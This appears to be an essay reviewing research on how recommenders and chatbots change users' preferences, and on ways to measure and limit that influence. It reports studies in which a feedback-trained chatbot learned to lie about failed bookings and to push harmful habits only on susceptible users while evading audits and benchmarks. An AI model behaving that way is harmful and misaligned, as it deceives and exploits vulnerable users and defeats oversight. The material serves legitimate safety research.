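Of the three ways of scoring, scoring by the final self is the closest to using later choices as ground truth. At the end of the three days, Bob can choose between a feed with conspiracy theories and one without. He chooses the conspiracy theories and says that the system was right about him all along. This way of scoring also constrains a system the least. When each moment counts separately, Bob's dislike on the first day lowers the system's score, and over one or two days the system gains nothing by converting him. Scoring by the final self leaves out that dislike, so even over a single day, conversion scores 100 and doing nothing scores 10. Carroll and colleagues think that ordinary RLHF comes close to final scoring, because labelers judge an answer after they have read it,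 when it may already have influenced them.

The proposal does require that the system not have shaped the choice, and Bob's choice fails that condition. But only that condition rules it out, because the choice itself is no different from that of someone who has always liked conspiracy theories.

Scoring by the initial self gives the right answer for Bob if he starts in his natural state. If the system first meets him as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one, and convert him again if he drifts back to his old views. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They mention a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences, which might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

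Scoring outcomes by a person's initial preferences does not remove a system's reasons to change that person. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, though he would be unhappy as one. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry. He then dislikes the life and scores each further day at −10, but the system continues because he would have approved before he became a poet.

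Defending the practice of scoring each moment by whoever is living through it, and accepting that Bob should be converted if he really enjoys his new beliefs that much, requires treating the scores from his two states as amounts of the same thing. Pettigrew's weighted average ran into the same difficulty. The scores also depend on how strongly each Bob objects. If natural Bob had scored the first exposure at −1,000, conversion would give the higher total only from the thirteenth day. Influenced Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and Carroll and colleagues see no end to this contest.

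### Looking further ahead

Lengthening a system's planning horizon, the number of future steps over which it tries to maximise its reward, helps with some kinds of influence and makes others worse. OpenAI blamed short-sightedness for these problems when it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

Clickbait illustrates the case for a long horizon. Suppose an ordinary article is worth 5 to a user each day. A misleading headline is worth 8 on the day, but she then loses trust in the app, and whatever it shows her afterwards is worth 1 a day. A system that looks one day ahead picks the headline. Over two days, that choice yields 9 instead of 10, and over a week, 14 instead of 35. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. In their version of the example, the far-sighted system shows news every day until the last,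 then shows clickbait because the user has no later day on which to punish it. A company that always measured satisfaction on a fixed date would give its system a similar opportunity to use clickbait.

For Bob, a long horizon is the problem. Over *H* days, converting him is worth −100 + 100(*H* − 1) and leaving him alone is worth 10*H*. Conversion wins when

$$100H-200>10H,\quad\text{that is, when } H>\tfrac{20}{9}\approx2.2$$

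so it pays from three days onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the average reward per step that a system can earn after changing the person is higher than the best it can earn without changing her, then a system that scores each moment by the person's current state will change her, given a long enough horizon. The size of the initial cost only affects how long is long enough. A campaign of persuasion that costs 1,000 in lost satisfaction and gains half a point a day would repay itself in about five and a half years.

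A longer horizon also makes more kinds of influence possible. No system can addict someone in a single step, but one that plans over a thousand steps might. No horizon is therefore safe in general. Waiting a month to judge will expose a misleading headline but may hide a slow change in taste, so an engineer has to know which danger is greater in each case.

### Incentives that training can reveal

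A system has an influence incentive whenever changing people would improve its score, but the incentive affects its behavior only if the system learns this. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if the learner would come to act on it given enough ability and training. They asked whether changing the training method could reveal an incentive without changing how the system is scored.

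The researchers built a simple test, a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating on the current step, but it lowers the reward on the next step by one point. The researchers set the learner to maximize only the current step's reward, so it should always defect. Cooperation is a sign that it has started giving up reward now to improve the conditions it will face later, as a recommender does when it cultivates an audience.

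Ordinary learners almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer layer of training, which ran many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large groups trained this way often cooperated. Every learner was still short-sighted, but those that happened to cooperate had left themselves in better circumstances, so they scored well and the outer layer copied them. A standard learning method with no outer layer also failed the test in three runs out of five, because it did not separate the effect of its present move from the effect of having made the same move before.

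Krueger and colleagues found the same thing in a toy news service, where each article shown made users slightly more interested in its topic and changed how likely they were to return. With the outer layer, the recommender became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and by more. In most runs, only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. The difference appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time.

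The researchers built the possibility of influence into their news service, so the experiment cannot show how easily real readers change. It does show how selection can favor systems that influence people. A company that tries several versions of a product and keeps whichever brings people back is adding an outer layer of selection by hand, as OpenAI did when it picked a version of GPT-4o in April 2025. An engineer can inspect each version's training, find no reason for it to influence anyone, and still end up choosing a version that influences people.

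Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied systems that plan ahead by design. They drew a causal diagram of a recommender. One path runs from a recommendation to the user's clicks to the reward, as the designer intended. Another runs from a recommendation to the user's opinions, and from those opinions to later clicks. A system that can get more reward through the second path has an incentive to change the user's opinions, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if the same training would have taught it to recommend something different in a world where recommendations had no effect on opinions.

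They then trained a system to recommend 30 political articles in a row from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. In the simulation, articles from the opposing side made users more partisan, a simplified version of an effect reported in research on social media. The most left-wing user began by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the rest. For part of the session, the system showed every user except the centrist articles they were unlikely to click. This hardened their views, and the system then got more clicks on articles from their own side.

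The system can quickly make up for the clicks it gives up. At her starting rate, that user would click on 12 of 30 left-wing articles. The simulation capped the click rate at 75%. If ten unwelcome articles were enough to take her to the cap, she would click on about one of them and on 15 of the next 20 articles, for a total of 16. Someone who tested the system only on those last 20 would conclude that it had identified her politics very accurately.

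The five simulated users were crude, and Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a learning method that reliably finds the best strategy in a small problem. They showed that tampering was the best strategy under their assumptions. Whether a commercial system would discover this strategy among millions of people depends on how strongly recommendations actually change people's opinions.

### Treating susceptible users differently

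Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, moved from toy recommenders to language models. They repeatedly trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety and that newer models have long surpassed. In one setting, the user wanted help booking a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, users talked about their problems as if to a therapist, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to return to a harmful habit, which it began doing within a few rounds.

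The researchers did not think most people would reward such encouragement, so they reduced the share of simulated users who did. When only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In the main version, the background information described susceptible users as gullible or overdependent, which made them easy to identify, but the chatbot still did this when the researchers removed that description.

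Among 1,000 users the chatbot would mistreat about 20, and all 20 would press thumbs-up, so the mistreatment would barely affect an average score. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none from those users. The trained chatbots usually scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful advice. When the researchers used another model to remove bad conversations from the training data, the chatbot in the booking task stopped lying and began talking people out of booking instead.

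Waiting for a later rating would not always have helped. In a third setting, users asked whether to try something risky, acted on the advice, and then rated the chatbot. The researchers designed the setting so that users who took the risk enjoyed it, and these users later gave higher ratings to the chatbot that had nudged them to take it. Williams and colleagues call this design unrealistic, but it resembles a real difficulty, since people can enjoy a first cigarette decades before smoking harms them.

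All of this evidence comes from simulated people whose feedback the researchers designed to be exploitable. Work from 2025 and 2026 adds evidence from real people. Experiments by Kirk and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues suggest that chatbots can change people in ways that would improve a score based on ratings or return visits. Neither group trained a chatbot on the reactions it measured, as Williams and colleagues did in simulation. OpenAI did train on real users' ratings before the GPT-4o update, but it did not say in its published account whether the model treated some users differently from others.

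### Influence and manipulation

A good teacher changes what her students want to read. People pay therapists to treat their fear of flying, and the treatment changes what they choose to do on holiday. If designers treated every effect on later choices as contamination, they would have to rule out some of the most useful things an AI system could do. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, therefore distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation.

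Researchers have not agreed on where manipulation begins. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reviewed existing definitions in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* and found that they draw on four considerations: whether the system had an incentive to influence the person, whether it did so intentionally, whether the influence was covert, and whether it caused harm. Each is hard to apply to software. A system may have an incentive and never act on it, or mislead someone by accident with no incentive. Intent is hard to establish when nobody can read a system's plans from its internal workings. Most people have little idea how a recommender works, so nearly all of its influence is covert in some sense. Harm has to be measured against what would have happened without the system, which is hard to know because people also change on their own.

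Rewards and probabilities alone cannot settle the matter either. Carroll and colleagues show this with a companion to Bob's story. Diana is lying tired on the couch, scrolling through bad news, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores being nudged at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she is full of energy and scores being nudged at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's case has the same numbers, and actions change his state in the same way. Any rule that considers only the rewards and the probabilities must therefore treat the two cases alike, so a rule that protects Bob from conspiracy theories also prevents the trainer from nudging Diana to exercise.

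Most people would judge the cases differently because of facts that the numbers omit. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, and exercise tends to make people feel better. Diana presumably signed up for a trainer, while Bob never asked anyone to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues accept that one could call their description incomplete and add such facts. They doubt that designers could ever add all the relevant ones, which seems right for a general assistant that talks to people about any subject. A designer could still record a few important ones, such as whether the system's claims were true and whether the user had asked for help in changing.

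Franklin and colleagues go further and suggest asking people about their "preference-change preferences", their views on how their own preferences should form. Someone might be glad if an app interested her in history through good essays, but not if it did so by making everything else tedious to find. Diana might say on a calm Sunday that she wants the trainer to ignore her when she is tired. That instruction would justify a nudge that her scores on the couch do not.

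It matters when Bob is asked, for the same reason that Carter refused to count consent produced by the interference itself. If someone asks him after his conversion, he will say he is grateful to the system for opening his eyes. His answer from before he saw any of the content would be better evidence, but relying on it lets his earlier views overrule his later ones, which could also have kept him from learning something true.

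## Ways to keep the check independent of the system

Neither of Bob's answers shows what he would have come to want if the system had never shown him a conspiracy theory. Nobody can observe that for Bob, but a company can estimate it for people like him by withholding the system from a randomly chosen holdout group. Other designs use a model to estimate how people's preferences would have developed without the system, remove the system's incentive to influence people, or ask people in advance how they are willing to change.

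### Accuracy with and without exposure

Suppose the reading app signs up 2,000 new users, uses each user's answers to predict whether they will choose essays or clips, and locks the predictions. For a month, it tailors the screens of a random half of the users to its predictions and shows the other half a random selection. Everyone then sees the same neutral screen, with an essay and a clip side by side, and picks one.

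| Locked prediction | Users in each group | Chose as predicted after random selection | Chose as predicted after the app's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 600 | 450 | 525 |
| Essay | 400 | 250 | 325 |
| Both | 1,000 | 700 | 850 |

Without a holdout group, the company would have only the last column and report that its predictions were 85% accurate. The predictions were right for only 70% of the users whose screens the app had not arranged. Predicting clips for everyone would have been right 60% of the time, so what the app learned at sign-up added 10 points and its own influence added another 15, with a margin of error of about 4 points. In each group 600 people chose clips, so comparing the overall shares would not have revealed the influence.

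The app has to lock its predictions at the start. If it kept updating them for the exposed group, it would also learn from watching those users for a month, and the 15 points would reflect both that learning and the app's influence. The comparison also can't separate good influence from bad. Some users may have chosen essays because the app showed them the first ones they had ever enjoyed.

Google's search advertising team used a similar final stage to test whether bad advertisements made people less likely to click on later ones. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the team showed two groups different advertisements for a long period, then treated both groups identically. Any remaining difference had to come from what people had seen before. To get results sooner, the team also gave the new version to a fresh random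 group each day and compared that group with people who had been using it for weeks. The team found strong long-term effects on smartphones, and Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile pages by about half over two years.

Early results can mislead in either direction. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, describe a test in which Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its news page with one for its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers think confused users had kept pressing it in the hope of reaching Outlook. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) proves that a new algorithm can keep more users during a test and still lose users in the long run, if one group of users grows quickly at first. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for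 the Long-Term* (2023) warns that early measurements can also badly understate a lasting benefit.

### Holdout groups with hidden exposure

Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021) point out in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* that the random 1% of users whom Twitter kept on a chronological feed still saw posts shared by people with personalised feeds. They expect this spillover to shrink the differences between the groups and make comparisons understate the effect of personalisation. In the reading-app example, if exposed users sent their favourite essays to friends in the holdout group, some of the 70% would be influence that the company had counted as learning.

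Twitter also used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking. This made business sense, but it meant the system being tested depended partly on the results of the test.

A company can also form its holdout group too late. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was switched off.

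Researchers who studied only the second group might have concluded that the algorithm had no political influence. The two groups may also have differed in how easily the feed could influence them, because people had chosen their original feeds themselves and only 24% had been using the chronological one.

Facebook avoids the problem of earlier exposure by assigning people to its advertising holdout group when they open an account. The group has seen almost no ads since 2013 and made up 0.5% of all users at the time of the study. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) asked 53,166 people inside and outside this group whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a randomly chosen sum. Each answer had a 2% chance of leading to a real offer. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook.

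People who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, which might suggest that they valued it less. But the median price for giving it up was $31.04 with advertisements and $31.95 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The study could reliably detect only differences of more than about $3.18 a month, so it doesn't rule out a small drop in value. An analyst who used only time spent or only price as ground truth would have missed that the two measures disagreed.

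There may soon be few people left who haven't used general AI tools and could serve as a comparison group. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI tools speed up software developers. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the estimated benefit too low. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part.

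A holdout group for a chat assistant would lose its most attached users in the same way, and others would switch to a rival. The company could still withhold one version or feature at random. This would show what that version or feature changed, but not what years of using assistants had already done to both groups.

### Estimating how people would have changed anyway

If no holdout group exists, researchers can try to simulate one. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. The model estimates each user's preferences and predicts how they would change under a different recommender, including one that a company has not yet released. The researchers compare the predicted changes with a baseline they call natural preference shifts,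 the changes that would occur if a recommender showed items at random.

They also trained recommenders to avoid large departures from this baseline. Let *r*(*u*) be the value that the chosen items would have to someone with preferences *u*. An ordinary recommender counts only the user's preferences at the time, *u*_t. The penalised version adds the value according to her initial preferences, *u*₀, and according to the preferences she would have had by then under random recommendations:

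$$\text{score at time }t=r(u_t)+r(u_0)+r(u_t^{\text{random}})$$

If a recommender has changed what someone wants, its items score well on the first term and badly on the other two. The researchers tested this on simulated users who tended to adopt preferences that were easier to satisfy.

| Recommender | Value by preferences at the time | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
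|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalised recommender that planned ahead scored best on users' preferences at the time, which it had changed, but its items had slightly negative value under their initial preferences. The penalty lowered its score on preferences at the time by 30% and greatly raised its other two scores.

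Those recommenders were trained directly on the simulated users, which no company could do with real people. When the researchers trained them on the learned model instead, the penalised version did almost as well. The learned model overrated the unpenalised version, giving it a total of 7.17 on the three measures when the true total was 3.36, but it still ranked the two versions correctly. An auditor could use such a model to decide which of two recommenders to distrust, but should be wary of using it to declare one safe.

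The method also has to assume how people's preferences lead to their choices. The estimates stayed fairly accurate when the researchers tried one wrong assumption, but the researchers acknowledge that real users may be much more complicated than the simulated ones.

A random recommender is an odd stand-in for having no recommender. If nine tenths of the reading app's catalogue were clips, a random selection would be mostly clips, and a user who came to like them would count as having changed "naturally". A more basic objection is that people can also change for the worse without a recommender, for example by becoming lonely or drifting into conspiracy theories. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object that the penalty ignores whether users welcome the change. Carroll and colleagues (2022) partly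 concede this, describing the natural baseline as one kind of change that designers might trust and accepting that the penalty will discourage some harmless changes.

### Removing the reward for influence

Another approach leaves people free to change but gives the system no credit for changing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if designers find it hard to say what it should be like and a system could easily do harm by manipulating it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Let *Z*ₐ be how the delicate part develops after action *a*, and *Z*_ā how it would develop after some harmless default action *ā*. If *U* is the total reward, then

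$$\text{ordinary: }\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,Z_a)],\qquad \text{path-specific: }\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a,Z_{\bar a})]$$

The path-specific version scores every action as though the person had developed as she would have after the default.

In their illustration, a robot is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 point by the long route and 10 by the short one, but a man is standing on the short route, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river to get the 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if he will stay where he is, so pushing him adds nothing to that reward and the agent takes the long route. If he falls in by accident, it takes the short route. Likewise, the reading app would keep serving a user whose tastes had changed, but changing those tastes would not increase its calculated reward.

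Farquhar and colleagues then used the toy news service from Krueger and colleagues' work on hidden incentives. Path-specific scoring slowed the change in users' interests but did not stop it, and accuracy did not noticeably fall. Users became more interested in whatever the service showed them, so even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. An accurate recommender changed them faster because it kept showing each user the same topic. Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if the side effects of the system's ordinary behaviour are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition stability and consider it hard to prove.

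Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects that the method needs, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions. They must also decide what is delicate and so needs protecting. In the news service, the researchers protected users' interests but let the recommender build loyalty, because they thought a good service deserves it. The fact that users wept over GPT-4o suggests that loyalty may also need protecting in a chat assistant.

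### When every self has a veto

Two stricter rules come from the 2024 paper in which Carroll and colleagues introduced Bob. The first lets a system please people as much as it can, as long as their beliefs, moods and wants develop exactly as they would have if it had done nothing. This forbids nearly everything a useful assistant does. For example, if a patient asks what her blood test means, a true answer changes her beliefs and probably her mood.

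The other rule permits influence if every self the person could become would accept it. For each of these selves, the system's behaviour must score at least as well as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved on for some selves without making things worse for others. If all of a user's possible selves would be glad to learn a language, the app may teach her one.

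Bob's case shows why this rule often recommends doing nothing. Natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories. Influenced Bob hates being shown nothing, but he can't veto it because inaction is the rule's baseline. Tired Diana likewise vetoes the nudge to exercise.

The more someone could change, the more possible selves could veto an action. If each self had a 90% chance of accepting it, independently of the others, 20 selves would all accept it only 12% of the time. Their opinions would overlap, which would raise that figure, but a general assistant could also lead a person to far more than 20 states of mind, which would lower it.

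Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either allows undesirable influence or can be too cautious to be practical. If no action passes the unanimity rule, they suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all. This seems too strong for a tutor or an exercise coach, whose customers are paying to change. Unanimity is more useful as a limit on what a system may do to someone without asking them.

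### Asking people how they want to change

Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike mushrooms and wish she liked them. Ashton and Franklin call these preferences about one's own preferences meta-preferences. They suggest that a recommender could tell people how an item is likely to change them and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. A user who wants to become interested in history could accept a month of history essays, and the company would then have a reason not to treat her new taste as contamination.

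A system that can change what people want might also change what they want to want. If the reading app persuades its user that long essays are for snobs, she may approve of losing her taste for them. The company could ask whether she approves of how she came to hold that opinion, but the app might have influenced that answer as well. As Ashton and Franklin note, the definition doesn't limit the number of levels.

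One reply is that a few levels of preference may be enough. A new fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing her wish to be healthy, and Ashton and Franklin cite Pettigrew for the claim that such higher-level preferences are more stable. A designer could therefore stop at the level where further questions no longer change the answer. She could also record people's answers before they first use the system, so that it can't influence those answers, though whatever they used before still could.

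Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that it is an open question how easily a recommender could change meta-preferences. Recording the answers early also brings back the risk of lock-in. A yearly review that the app neither writes nor schedules would be a reasonable compromise. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak wish about one's own preferences should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a recommender should not take away someone's pop songs just because she vaguely feels that she ought to like opera.

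### Conditions on the choice itself

Designers can also change the circumstances of the later choice so that fewer things can distort it.

| Condition | What it helps to detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows how things turned out | False claims and bad forecasts | Harm that she has no reason to suspect |
| She waits before choosing | Temptation and passing flattery | Lasting attachment |
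| The default varies at random | Inertia | A strong habit |
| Leaving is quick and free | Lock-in through effort or cost | Friends who all stay |
| The system under test does not present the options | Steering at the moment of choice | Tastes that it has already changed |

The most direct evidence on these conditions comes from the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, which showed how much it helps to know the outcome before judging.

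Independence matters more as people ask assistants to help them decide. If a user asks the assistant under test whether she should keep using it, her decision to do so is poor evidence that she wants it. A second assistant from another company would be more independent, although it may have learned similar habits from similar data. The company testing its assistant could also give the same facts and options to people who have never used it. Their choices could reveal a general bias but would be little evidence of the user's own particular tastes.

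Reflective elicitation goes further by asking people to reconsider their choices before anyone counts them. The evidence for it comes mainly from the experiments that showed people two conflicting choices on one screen. The reading app's maker could copy Benjamin and colleagues' design, including the placebo screens. The app would show a user her sign-up answers beside her evening choices and let her stand by either, both or neither. The participants in those experiments hadn't spent months with a system that gained from their answers, so the results support reflection as a remedy for confusion more than for influence, and Bob could still choose the conspiracy theories after reflecting at length.

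Preferring calm, unhurried choices is also a judgement. Franklin and colleagues observe that people may feel their true preferences emerge when they are excited or moved. To them, the choices made in a quiet Sunday review could seem the least authentic of the week.

### Scoring one inference several ways

Since each design misses something, a company could score the same locked predictions against several later measures and publish all the results. It would record what users predict, want and are willing to become before they see the app, then assign the holdout group. After a month it would collect choices on the neutral screen. It would then suspend the app for a month, repeat the test, and finally show people their own records and ask which choices they stand by. Continuing the earlier example, the results might be:

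| Later measure | Locked predictions that matched |
|---|---|
| Neutral screen, holdout group | 70% |
| Neutral screen, exposed group | 85% |
| Neutral screen, exposed group after a month away | 78% |
| Choice the exposed group stands by after seeing both records | 66% |

The average, about 75%, matches none of these measures. Taken separately, they suggest that the app's ranking added 15 points, that about half of this increase faded during the break, and that some users, on reflection, rejected choices the app had predicted correctly. The company could ask a sample of users the same question twice within a few days to see how much of each gap was ordinary inconsistency. It could keep acting on its predictions for users whose measures agree, and ask the others what they want. Users' answers at the start about which changes they would accept would help the company decide whether the remaining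 influence was a fault in the app or a service to users.

A small study can detect a large influence. About 120 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 85%. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 72%, the company would need about 8,000 in each group, and more if many people dropped out during the break. Hohnhold and colleagues' studies usually ran for about three months, and they describe such work as slow and expensive. The holdout group also gets a worse service, everyone has to answer more questions, and an AI company may have replaced the model before the results arrive. A short version with a holdout group and one neutral screen would be practical for most releases, with the full protocol kept for products that people use every day for advice or companionship.

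A company that publishes several measures can also optimize for them. If it tests ten versions and releases the one that scores best, it may select the version that is best at influencing the results of the neutral screen, the return after a break and the final review. An outside auditor could make this harder by running one of the measures and withholding the results from the people who choose between versions.
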